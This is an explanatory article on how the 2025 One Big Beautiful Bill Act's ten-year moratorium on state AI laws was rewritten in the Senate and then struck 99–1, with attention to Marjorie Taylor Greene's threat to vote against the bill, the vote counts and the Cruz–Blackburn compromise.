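# Marjorie Taylor Greene's role in the Senate's 99–1 removal of the AI moratorium

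## What was the AI moratorium, and what did it need to become law?

The AI moratorium was a clause in the 2025 US budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence. In the original version, the ban would have lasted ten years. The bill, H.R. 1 or the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, carried President Donald Trump's tax and spending program. The House of Representatives passed it with the clause on May 22, 2025. The Senate deleted the clause by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, and Trump signed the bill without it on July 4.

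Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative from Georgia and at the time an ally of Trump, voted for the bill in May. On June 3 she said she had not known about the clause and threatened to vote against the final bill unless Congress removed the clause.

When she made that threat, the bill still had to pass the Senate, where budget rules forced Republicans to rewrite the clause on a different legal basis.

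### What the House text barred

Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, put the moratorium clause at 450 words, in a bill of well over 600 pages. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1*, it comes directly after a grant of $500 million to the Department of Commerce for modernizing federal computer systems with commercial AI. The clause would have barred states, and the cities and counties within them, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that enter interstate commerce, for ten years from enactment. It defined an automated decision system as any process derived from AI, statistical modeling or data analytics whose score or recommendation materially influences a human decision, which would probably include an ordinary credit-scoring formula.

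Because the moratorium banned enforcement, it would have covered existing laws as well as new ones. States could still have passed AI laws, but those laws would have had no effect until the ten years ended. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, Haykel (2025) reviewed a sample of enacted state laws for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied against the clause. He judged that the clause would likely void an Illinois law against discriminatory uses of AI in employment and a Utah law that requires businesses to disclose some uses of generative AI to consumers. It might also have voided a Texas privacy law, because that law lets people opt out of automated profiling. California's rules for its own agencies' use of AI would probably have survived, because they do not affect interstate commerce. The lead sponsors of the Utah and Texas laws were Republicans.

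The House text still let states enforce laws whose main purpose was to help people deploy AI or to speed up permits for it, as well as any provision that carried a criminal penalty. Between the committee stage and the floor vote, House Republicans added the criminal-penalty exception and the words about interstate commerce. A committee spokesperson told IAPP, the news service of a privacy professionals' association, that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and dealt partly with child sexual abuse material.

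It is harder to settle how the clause would have affected general laws, such as those against fraud or discrimination. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a set of questions and answers by two supporters, maintained that such laws would still bind AI companies as long as they treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. The bill includes that condition but joins it with "and" to the one about helping deployment, so read literally, a civil law had to meet both to qualify for the exception. Supporters had a fair answer, which is that a general fraud law does not "regulate AI" and so needs no exception. Frazier and Thierer also pointed out that courts often read preemption (federal law overriding state law) narrowly where the wording is doubtful, but conceded that lawyers dispute whether this applies when Congress preempts expressly. Judges would have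 had to decide the question for each state law.

### Where the idea came from

Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, had proposed a "learning period moratorium" in a May 2024 article. He took the idea to Congress's Joint Economic Committee the following month, and his written testimony in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (Thierer, 2024) reprints the article. He modeled the proposal on the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which kept states from imposing discriminatory taxes on online commerce.

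Thierer wanted the moratorium to hold back not only state rules but also new federal ones, including any general AI regulator or licensing scheme. He expected to leave areas such as education, insurance and law enforcement to the states. The House kept only the limits on states and left out those exceptions.

On April 3, 2025, he proposed the idea to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, the panel that would write the clause, in comments titled *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, asked witnesses about a moratorium at a hearing on May 8 and later said he would put a ten-year one into his own bill. The House moved first, and the Energy and Commerce majority staff published the language in a memo on May 11, according to IAPP's *House Commerce Committee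 floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*. The committee, chaired by Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, approved its part of the bill on May 14. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to remove the clause before the floor vote but lost in the Rules Committee. The House passed the whole bill on May 22.

### The case for it

Supporters pointed first to the number of state AI bills. State lawmakers had filed more than 1,000 in 2025, Tuquero reported, and 28 states and the Virgin Islands had adopted or enacted at least 75 measures. A company that sells software nationally has to comply with every measure that applies to it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, complained in May that it was difficult to comply with 50 sets of rules, but the argument is stronger for small firms, which cannot spread legal costs over billions in revenue. The American Innovators Network,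 a startup lobby, made this point in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, a collection of endorsements published by Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee. Some opponents agreed, including Haykel, who accepted that preemption could in principle spare small businesses high compliance costs but objected to what this particular text would override.

Supporters also made a constitutional argument. "AI doesn't understand state borders," Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio told Fortune (2025), and the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Cruz added that no single state should write the rules for the whole country. A large state can do so in practice if companies find it cheaper to build one product that meets the strictest standard.

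The second concern was China. Cruz argued on CNBC on June 5 that a patchwork of state laws would push AI development abroad and make America lose the race. Representative Jay Obernolte of California, who co-chaired the House's bipartisan AI task force, called a large collection of state laws "the fastest way to secure Chinese dominance of AI." Neither estimated how much state laws would slow American AI development, which is difficult to do. Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticizes the tech industry, replied that safer design would earn trust and so help adoption in the long run, an effect that is equally hard to measure.

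Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce also asked for a "time out" to let Congress settle the matter for the whole country. Obernolte wanted the pause early because, he said, states become attached to frameworks they have built. He blamed that attachment for the failure of a federal privacy law the year before. If he was right, each new state AI law would make a national one less likely.

The clause did not commit Congress to write any rules. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) objected that it took power from the states without setting minimum standards or creating oversight in return. Frazier and Thierer answered that Congress had done the same for the internet in the 1990s, when it cleared away state barriers and relied on general law. Their position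 is coherent, but it supports having few AI-specific rules at any level, whereas Heather and others wanted room to write national rules. Both groups could support the clause only as long as the question of what would follow it was left open.

### Reconciliation and the Byrd rule

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. But reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority after limited debate. A moratorium inside the budget bill therefore needed no Democratic votes, while a separate bill would have needed at least seven.

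The Byrd rule keeps provisions without a real budget effect out of reconciliation bills. Frazier and Thierer thought the moratorium was most vulnerable under two of the rule's six tests, which exclude provisions that have no effect on federal spending or revenue and provisions whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. Supporters pointed to the $500 million for federal computer systems, and argued that a uniform national market would raise growth and therefore tax revenue. Both arguments were weak, because the Department of Commerce could have spent the $500 million whether or not any state paused its AI laws, and the growth argument would admit almost any law that somebody expects to help business.

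The Senate parliamentarian, at the time Elizabeth MacDonough, advises on whether a provision passes these tests. If she finds that it fails and a senator raises a point of order, the provision drops out of the bill unless 60 senators vote to keep it. Moreno, who supported the House clause, said in May that he was unsure it could get through.

### From a ban to a condition on money

Cruz published his first rewrite on June 5. The Byrd rule lets a provision stay in a reconciliation bill if it is a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending, according to *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), a memo from the Institute for Law & AI. Congress cannot use reconciliation simply to forbid states to regulate AI, but it can offer them money on the condition that they don't. So Cruz added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access, and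 Deployment (BEAD) program and made a ten-year pause in AI regulation a condition of eligibility. (This was separate from the $500 million in the House bill, which had a different purpose.) A committee aide confirmed to reporters that the Byrd rule had prompted the change, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). The rewrite also dropped the House's exception for criminal laws. As an example of a law the Senate text could have blocked, Alvarez cites a Utah statute that extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images.

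MacDonough approved the provision on June 21, which surprised many observers. On June 25, Cruz released an updated text that called the moratorium a "temporary pause." His committee insisted that it was voluntary because a state that did not want a share of the new $500 million could ignore it.

The main dispute became whether that was true, because BEAD already had $42.45 billion from the 2021 infrastructure law. Split evenly among the 56 states and territories BEAD serves, the new fund comes to about $9 million each, which California or New York could refuse without much difficulty. The existing money comes to roughly $760 million each, and few governors could turn that down.

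The June 25 text applied the pause to any state receiving money under "this section." *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), from the Center for American Progress, explained that "this section" was the statute governing all of BEAD. The government had already obligated the older money, or legally committed it to the states, but had not yet paid most of it out. The new text let federal officials cancel those commitments if a state broke the pause. It also required all states, even those that wanted none of the new fund, to certify compliance in their regular reports.

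Cruz's office responded that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed the condition applied only to the new $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025). Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on his committee, maintained that it applied to the full $42 billion. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs BEAD, did not help Cruz's case when he posted the same day that the bill created "a single national standard for AI," which an optional program worth $9 million a state was unlikely to do.

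Cantwell and the Center for American Progress both opposed the moratorium on other grounds, so their reading needs some independent support. Arnold and Bullock thought a court would most likely read the text the same way. The stronger evidence is that MacDonough, the parliamentarian, reopened her own review. She met Cruz and Cantwell on the night of June 25, and Cantwell told reporters the next day that MacDonough had asked for a rewrite, as Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025) reported.

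On June 27 the Senate parliamentarian approved the provision again, on the understanding that its conditions "only apply to the new $500 million," according to the Senate Democrats' announcement, quoted in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Cruz declared the issue settled. Republicans published a corrected text the same day that removed nearly all the language at issue, though the Center for American Progress thought one remaining phrase might apply to the older money. Arnold and Bullock were still worried on June 30 that an AI company might be able to invoke the pause in court against a state that had taken the money, because the pause was still worded as a prohibition. That would give outsiders a right to sue, which is not a condition of a grant.

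The ruling meant that the moratorium could stay in the bill with a simple majority. The House had passed a ban that bound every state, but the version MacDonough cleared on June 27 bound, at least by design, only states that chose to take a modest grant. By then Cruz was also looking for Republican votes, which led him two days later to agree to a compromise five-year moratorium with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee.

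### Back to the House

Both chambers must pass the same text for a bill to become law, so the House has to vote again if the Senate changes a bill it has passed. Republicans could have avoided that second vote only by passing the House bill unchanged in the Senate, and the moratorium alone made that nearly impossible under the Byrd rule. Greene was therefore going to get another vote on the bill whatever the Senate did with the moratorium.

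Republicans had narrow majorities in both chambers. They held the Senate by 53 to 47, as The Texas Tribune noted while Cruz was still gathering support. With every Democrat opposed, they could lose three of their own and still pass the bill on the vice president's tie-breaking vote. A united Democratic caucus needed four Republicans to remove the moratorium by amendment. In the House, Inside Privacy reported a final vote on July 3 of 218 to 214, with two Republicans and all the Democrats against, which implies a balance of 220 Republicans to 212 Democrats. Republicans could lose three votes there too, but not four, because a tie defeats a bill in the House.

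## What did Greene do, and how much power did her threat carry?

Greene voted yes when the House passed the bill on May 22, 2025. On June 3, she posted on X that she had not known about the moratorium on pages 278 and 279. She called it a violation of states' rights, wrote that she would have voted no if she had known, and asked the Senate to take it out. She added that when the bill came back to the House, "I will not vote for it with this in it." Fox News published the post and interviewed her about it the next day.

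She repeated the threat on June 5 while presiding over a House Oversight Committee hearing on AI and the federal government. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, she said there that in May she had thought she was voting on taxes, energy and border security.

At that point Greene may not have expected to have to carry out her threat. She had heard that the Byrd rule might remove the clause in the Senate, according to *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Hotly Debated on Hill* (Caldwell, 2025), an article for the conservative news site The Daily Signal. That became much less likely on June 21, when the parliamentarian approved Cruz's rewrite. Two days later Greene called the moratorium a "POISON PILL" and a "dirty trick," and wrote that the people who had sneaked it in would be to blame if the bill failed. *‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ Could Be Killed by This Under-the-Radar Disagreement*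 (Caldwell, 2025) quoted both remarks. The new wording had not changed her position. She told Matt Gaetz, a former Republican congressman with a show on One America News, that she could not vote for the bill with the moratorium in it.

On July 1, after the Senate had removed the clause, Greene wrote that she had told the White House she could not support the bill if it included the moratorium. Newsmax's *Rep. Greene* (2025) quotes the post, which also thanked Blackburn for getting the clause removed. Greene did not say whom she had told or when. She still described the moratorium as a ten-year ban, although Cruz and Blackburn had agreed two days earlier to cut it to five, so it is not certain whether she would have opposed the shorter version. In June she had promised to oppose "any bill" that took this power from the states, which suggests she would have.

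Greene voted for the final bill on July 3. The only House Republicans who voted against it were Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania (Hutzler and Peller, 2025, *The 2 House Republicans who voted no on Trump's sweeping domestic policy bill*). Greene's threat had depended on the AI moratorium, which the Senate had removed, so she kept her word without having to vote against Trump's bill.

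### Her reasons

Greene's main reason was states' rights. She told Fox News that she had trusted Republicans not to destroy federalism in the bill, and that her objection held whichever party was in charge. She also doubted that most states would regulate heavily. She predicted that governors who wanted AI jobs would pass few rules, and said that states that passed more had a right to do so, as Caldwell reported in *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025). These points do not address the supporters' complaint about having to meet the strictest state's rules.

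She also argued that nobody could know what AI would be capable of in ten years, and that even its creators could not say whether it would "kill us all." The experts at the June 5 hearing partly supported her. MeriTalk reported that they generally agreed a patchwork of state laws could limit innovation, but they could not predict what rules the technology would need in a decade. This uncertainty is a better argument against a ten-year moratorium than against a short one.

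Greene also worried about jobs in her manufacturing district, where unemployment was 2.8 percent. She feared that AI could push the rate up to one of the highest in the country, and she wanted Georgia to be free to pass laws protecting workers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) listed state laws that mostly had other aims, such as curbing deepfakes and banning algorithmic discrimination, so she was probably concerned about laws that states might want later.

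FOX 10 Phoenix's *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) also reported her warning that governments might use eminent domain, the power to take private property, to "link the future Skynet." Skynet is the AI that turns on humanity in the Terminator films. Of her reasons, this is the hardest to connect to the clause, which gave no one the power to take land. She called herself "pro-humanity" and rejected transhumanism, the idea of using technology to move beyond human limits.

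### Ridicule, and the Speaker's refusal

Critics in both parties mocked Greene for not having read the bill. Representative Eric Swalwell, a California Democrat, told her with an expletive that reading it was her one job, and the conservative commentator Dana Loesch made the same point more politely. Greene replied that representatives should be willing to admit mistakes, and that the loss of state power mattered more than her missing "a little clause."

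She also blamed the length of the bill, which ran to 1,037 pages and kept changing until the last minute. The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025) partly supports her. House leaders finished the final version at 10:40 p.m. the night before the vote, leaving members about eight hours to read it. But the moratorium had been public since May 11, so Greene and her staff had more than a week to find it.

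Greene was wrong to claim that nobody had mentioned the clause before she did. Representative Brendan Boyle, a Pennsylvania Democrat, wrote that he had brought it up during the House debate, and Luz Rivas had tried to remove it in the Rules Committee.

Speaker Mike Johnson refused to drop the clause. When Caldwell asked him on June 4 whether he would remove it for Greene, he said he had been talking to her. He said some of the analysis behind the clause was classified, and that heavy regulation by Democratic states could leave the country behind China. He said he and Trump both liked the clause "in its current form." He also said states could still pass criminal laws and laws of general applicability, and Congress could write federal rules for AI. Greene answered that she had not read that federal bill yet and would not give up state power for a promise.

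The White House defended the clause as well. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied to Greene's criticism on X that the "America First" position was a moderate federal regime that would help the country win the AI race. Greene suspected that the White House was partly responsible for the clause. She told Caldwell that White House legislative staff had written the bill with the House committees, and she questioned where the provision had come from.

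At the June 5 hearing, Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana gave a milder reading. He said that states could still pass AI laws and that the federal government was only requesting a pause in enforcement, but the House text was a prohibition.

### What one vote was worth

The idea that Greene could defeat the bill came from the 215–214 House vote in May. If she had voted no and no one else had changed their vote, the bill would have failed 214 to 215.

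But Johnson had votes in reserve. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of May 21, 2025* (2025) lists 215 Republicans in favor, two against and one "present," which leaves two of the party's 220 members unaccounted for. The Washington Examiner's *The five House Republicans who didn’t vote for Trump’s ‘big, beautiful bill’* (2025) reports that Andrew Garbarino of New York had fallen asleep, according to Johnson, and that David Schweikert of Arizona had put his voting card in too late. Johnson joked that the margin should have been 217 to 214.

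If both men had voted, the bill would have passed 216 to 215 even with Greene voting no. Andy Harris of Maryland, chairman of the hard-line conservative House Freedom Caucus, voted "present." If he and Greene had both voted no, the bill would have failed on a tie, but Harris said he voted "present" to help the bill advance.

In July every member voted. The Clerk of the House recorded 218 to 214 on the final bill, with nobody absent and nobody "present."

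| Scenario | Yes | No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, as cast | 215 | 214 | Passes |
| May, Greene votes no | 214 | 215 | Fails |
| May, Greene votes no and both absentees vote yes | 216 | 215 | Passes |
| July, as cast | 218 | 214 | Passes |
| July, Greene votes no | 217 | 215 | Passes |
| July, Greene and one more Republican vote no | 216 | 216 | Fails on a tie |

Caldwell had written in June that House leaders "probably cannot afford to lose Greene's vote." If everyone else had voted as they did in July, the bill would still have passed without her vote, but it would have failed if leaders had lost one more.

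Two Republicans, Massie and Warren Davidson of Ohio, had already voted no in May when Greene made her threat, as NewsNation's *Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene says she’ll oppose Trump’s budget bill over AI* noted. Greene would have been the third, and Republicans could not lose a fourth. If she held firm, any other Republican could have stopped the bill by joining her, even for reasons unrelated to AI. Representative Scott Perry of Pennsylvania, for example, wrote that Freedom Caucus members expected "MASSIVE improvements" from the Senate. A fiscal conservative unhappy with the Senate's spending cuts would have had much more bargaining power if Greene's vote was already lost.

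Davidson opposed the bill in May because of the deficit but voted for it in July, when Fitzpatrick joined Massie in opposing it. If Davidson had voted no again and the other votes had stayed the same, Greene's vote would have decided the bill.

### Who might have joined her?

Another defector would most likely have come from the Freedom Caucus. For *Could Artificial Intelligence Regulation Fight Doom 'Big, Beautiful Bill'?*, Caldwell (2025) asked caucus members in late June, a few days before the Senate vote, whether the moratorium was high on their radar. "Not at all," said Harris, the caucus chairman. "That's not going to be a deal-breaker for anyone." The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, gave nearly the opposite account after the vote, writing that the caucus had rallied against the moratorium.

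His colleagues were not much more concerned. Eric Burlison of Missouri said the clause was not a deal-breaker for him and that he could see both sides. Michael Cloud of Texas was focused on spending levels, and Mark Harris of North Carolina did not consider AI a "top-tier issue." Chip Roy of Texas sounded closer to Greene when he said states used AI regulations to protect their constituents, but Caldwell did not report that Roy had threatened to vote against the bill.

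The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, announced a brewing "House Freedom Caucus backlash" on June 25. The only person it quoted under that heading was Greene, who had already left the caucus. Harris's statement is better evidence of the caucus's position than this announcement or Carnegie's brief remark, unless that position changed in the last days of June.

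There were other hints of support. Bloomberg Government reported that conservative House Republicans had vowed to oppose the provision, but it did not name them, and a member can oppose a provision and still vote for the bill that contains it. Greene hinted on June 5 that "many powerful people" were behind her, though earlier that week she had told The New York Times she was not sure whether colleagues had similar concerns about provisions they had missed. One colleague, Mike Flood of Nebraska, did regret missing a provision, but it was a different one, on judges' power to hold people in contempt. In the Washington Examiner's *AI provision in 'big, beautiful bill' splits Republicans*, he said he thought the AI provision had merit.

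None of these accounts names a second House Republican who threatened to vote against the bill because of the moratorium. A second would more likely have been someone with another grievance.

### Would she have carried it out?

Adam Thierer, who had proposed the moratorium in 2024, had doubts about Republican resistance in general. He spoke to Nguyen for *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, a July 2025 article in The Verge. They spoke on June 30, just after Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina had criticized the budget bill and announced his retirement. Nguyen writes that Trump had forced Tillis out. Thierer did not want to suggest that the same would happen to Greene, but said that many Republicans "live in fear of being primaried" (losing their party's primary to a challenger) for opposing Trump's priorities.

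Thierer wanted the moratorium to pass, so he had an interest in playing down the threat. But Greene did have reasons to back down. She supported the bill's tax cuts and border security money, and she declared her loyalty to Trump while making the threat. The White House wanted the bill finished by July 4, and a defeat in the House would have made that deadline very hard to meet.

On the other hand, she had called the issue a red line and repeated her promise for about three weeks. She had also admitted that she voted for the clause without reading it, so knowingly voting for it again would have made her look worse.

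Greene's threat was probably most credible if her vote would not decide whether the bill passed. A no vote that left the bill ahead by 217 to 215 would have let her keep her promise without costing Trump his law. If another Republican had already defected, her no vote would have defeated the president's main legislation, and she would have faced far more pressure. Senate Republicans could not be sure which situation they would face, so even a doubtful threat gave them some reason to remove the clause.

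### What reporters and senators credited to her

There is better evidence that Greene drew attention to the moratorium. Nguyen wrote that pro-Trump media took up the issue in early June, when Greene admitted she had missed the clause. The Washington Examiner reported that it gained "outsize attention" after her announcement. This is plausible, since a close Trump ally who regretted her vote was easier to write about than two pages of legal text.

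Caldwell went further in his June 6 article, writing that the Senate had been "increasingly scrutinizing" the provision since Greene spoke out. The timing fits, but much of the scrutiny he described concerned the Byrd rule, which would have come up without her. The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation* described Greene's opposition as the "first significant vocal opposition" from a Republican member. That may be true of the House, but Senators Blackburn and Josh Hawley of Missouri had objected around the time of the House vote, according to IAPP's *Congressional pushback on proposed US state-level AI law moratorium increases*.

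Some observers treated her as an obstacle to passage. IAPP wrote that sending the bill back with the moratorium intact "may prove costly" because of her. Lawyers at Covington wrote in Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) that the moratorium's supporters had to consider her opposition as well as the doubts in the Senate. Both were judging the risk she posed before anyone knew how the votes would turn out.

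The senators gave her threat less weight, at least in public. Hawley told NOTUS, a Washington news site, on June 3 that her opposition was "great," but that he hoped to kill the provision in the Senate. Cruz told the same site that he was not too concerned about her, and instead discussed the Byrd rule. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky doubted that the provision would change, and thought the only way to change anything was to refuse to vote for the bill while it contained the provision. Greene was using that tactic, but the Washington Examiner did not quote him mentioning her.

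Other Republican senators had their own reasons. Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's musicians and artists, Rick Scott of Florida wanted states to be able to innovate, and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin wanted to let them experiment. No senator or Senate aide in any of these accounts named Greene's threat as a reason to remove the moratorium. The threat could still have influenced them, because party leaders count House votes in private and senators have little to gain from crediting a House member. But the Republican staffers and conservative tech lobbyists tracking the Senate votes told Nguyen that the moratorium collapsed instead because of the pressure campaign that podcaster Steve Bannon and conservative activist Mike Davis ran on June 30.

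## Why did the Cruz–Blackburn compromise collapse, and why was the vote 99–1?

The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the whole moratorium during the vote-a-rama, the long run of amendment votes before the final vote on a budget bill. Shortly before the vote-a-rama began, on the morning of Monday, June 30, Republicans seemed to have saved the moratorium. Blackburn, its most outspoken critic among Senate Republicans, had agreed with Cruz the night before on a shorter version, and Punchbowl News described the dispute as a floor problem that the party "might have solved."

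### What Blackburn got

The deal cut the moratorium from ten years to five but kept the link to the new $500 million, according to The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*. It also listed kinds of state law that could stay in force, including laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

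Cruz and Blackburn filed the deal as amendment 2602, which the Congressional Record (2025) prints in full. The House text exempted general laws only if they helped companies deploy AI, a condition the amendment did not include.

The exemption for voices and likenesses mattered to Blackburn because of the ELVIS Act, which Tennessee passed in 2024 to protect songwriters and performers from unauthorized AI fakes of their voices and images (Insurance Journal, 2025). She had also spent years on the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that would make tech companies take steps to protect children from harmful material, such as posts about eating disorders. As chairman of the Commerce Committee, Cruz could help or stall her bill. *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, cites a Politico report that she accepted the compromise partly because she thought it would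 make him more likely to advance the bill. On Sunday she said she was "pleased" with the new exemptions, News From The States reported.

### The burden condition

The exemptions let a state enforce a listed law only if the law addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models and systems.

At 9:55 that night, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) published a short analysis of those words. In *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that the condition would probably cancel the exemptions Blackburn had asked for, and used the ELVIS Act as an example. The act would qualify as a law protecting a person's voice and likeness, but only if it put no disproportionate burden on AI. In their view, it almost exclusively targets AI systems and what they produce, so AI companies would bear nearly all of the burden, and a court could well call that disproportionate. If Tennessee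 had taken the grant, it would then be unable to enforce the act for five years. They considered whether the condition might apply only to the last item on the list, common law, but thought the punctuation made that unlikely.

Tennessee could reasonably have replied that the amendment named likeness laws as an example of what it exempted, and a judge might have doubted that Congress listed them only to deny them the exemption. The state could also have kept the act in force by turning down the money. But Arnold and Bullock expected companies to be able to sue under the moratorium, so Tennessee would probably still have had to defend the act in court.

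Adam Thierer, who had first proposed a moratorium, interpreted the condition differently in the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. He thought the list only spelled out the existing exemption for general laws, and he predicted that states would stretch it to regulate AI under other names. But he did not say how he interpreted "disproportionate." Arnold and Bullock pointed out that the previous Senate text had exempted general laws without any test of burden. Blackburn had therefore halved the length of the moratorium but may have narrowed its exemptions.

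On Monday, a coalition of more than 130 groups took up the point, objecting that many recent state laws "burden AI systems by design" because states wrote them to deal with problems AI had created. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* collected their statement with about two dozen others. Groups speaking for the musicians and children Blackburn had meant to protect also objected. Songwriters of North America said in one of the collected statements that the compromise still left creators without enough protection. Common Sense Media, a children's media group, complained that Cruz and Blackburn had not consulted it.

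Cantwell went further in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. She argued that the amendment would override state robocall laws, some of them decades old, because those laws treat automatic dialers differently from human callers. She also claimed that states and parents would have to prove that a law imposed no undue burden, but the amendment did not specify who would have to prove this.

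### June 30, hour by hour

Nguyen gave the most detailed account of that Monday, relying heavily on Bannon and Davis. Davis, who runs the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, phoned Bannon at 8 a.m. and asked for the first hour of his show, *War Room*. Bannon had assumed a deal Blackburn accepted would satisfy Trump's populist supporters, but Davis told him the deal was worse than the original proposal.

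On air, they attacked the moratorium as "AI amnesty" for large tech companies and urged viewers to contact their senators. Davis later said that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts. If all the contacts went to the 53 Republican senators, each office received about 170. An office would notice that many, especially about an obscure clause, but the total is not huge for a national campaign.

After Davis went off the air, Bannon spoke to Blackburn. By his account, he told her that his audience would support her and that she didn't need to compromise. Cantwell and Ed Markey of Massachusetts also filed an amendment that day to delete the clause, so Blackburn would probably have had to vote on it publicly even if she had kept to the deal.

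By 2 p.m. a lobbyist was texting Nguyen that Blackburn might offer her own amendment. Around 6 p.m. Bannon announced on his show that she had abandoned the compromise, while a Republican aide was telling reporters that she still supported it. At about 8 p.m. Blackburn confirmed that she had abandoned it. An hour later she filed amendment 2814, with Cantwell as cosponsor. Its full text was "Strike section 40012," which would delete the $500 million along with the moratorium.

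Susan Collins of Maine, one of the more moderate Republicans, then joined them. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) and EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) list her among the sponsors. "The night is young," Cruz told a reporter around 10 p.m.

Supporters of the moratorium now hoped that Trump would rescue it. A public endorsement would have made it harder for his Senate allies to vote for removal, and lobbyists heard that one was coming at 1 a.m., but it never came. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an AI lobbying group, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that everyone realized around one o'clock that the votes weren't there.

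Cruz rose to speak at 4:04 a.m., according to the Senate Press Gallery log (2025). He said the deal would have passed easily, but "the other side" had backed out. He blamed outside interests and named opponents such as China, California governor Gavin Newsom and teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten. He did not mention Bannon, Davis or any other conservative opponent.

Cruz then withdrew the compromise and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which doesn't record how each senator voted. Blackburn thanked him for his work, said that Congress had repeatedly failed to pass laws on new technology while the states had acted, and asked for a recorded vote. The vote lasted from 4:09 to 4:24. On record vote 363, 99 senators voted to remove the moratorium, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against.

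### Why Trump stayed silent

Trump appears to have liked the compromise in private. Cruz told the Senate that the president had called it "a terrific agreement" when they spoke the night before. But Axios reported afterwards that Trump had never publicly said anything specific about the ban.

Davis took some credit for that. He told the Associated Press (*How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*, 2025) that he had texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral, despite pressure from David Sacks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Cruz. He told Nguyen that he had also lobbied key people in the administration. Davis is the only source for both claims, and nobody in the White House has explained the silence.

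Trump also had an obvious reason to say nothing, because he wanted the whole bill by July 4, and by Monday night endorsing the moratorium might have tied him to a clause that was about to lose. After the vote, the White House said he was "fully supportive" of the Senate's bill. His silence probably made it easier for Republicans to abandon the moratorium, but by then Blackburn had dropped the deal and Collins had joined her.

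### From 47 votes to 51

Blackburn's amendment needed the votes of four Republicans and all 47 members of the Democratic caucus, including two independents. With only three Republicans, it would have failed on a tie, as three other amendments did during the same vote-a-rama, unless Vice President JD Vance voted to remove a clause the White House had defended.

Hawley and Rand Paul already opposed the moratorium. Together with the Democrats, they made 49 votes against it, so on Monday morning Cruz could still win without the two Republicans. Blackburn's switch brought the opposition to 50, and Collins brought it to 51.

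This count may have been too cautious. Woolf also lists Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the Republicans who rebelled. If by Monday morning he was already certain to vote for removal, Blackburn was the 51st vote and the moratorium was lost as soon as she changed sides. But *AI Moratorium Stripped from BBB*, an article by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a post by a reporter who spoke to Cruz after Blackburn's switch and counted only three likely Republican votes against the moratorium. Davis replied at the time that there were more than three. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska also became a cosponsor of the strike amendment, but the Congressional Record doesn't give the time.

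Blackburn's decision to withdraw from the compromise mattered most on either count. If she had kept supporting it, Cruz would probably have had the votes to replace the ten-year moratorium with the five-year one.

### Why 99?

Once 51 senators supported removal, the remaining Republicans could no longer save the clause. Voting to keep it would only have put them on record as siding with large tech companies against Republican governors and children's safety groups. Cruz, who had written the Senate version, voted to remove it too.

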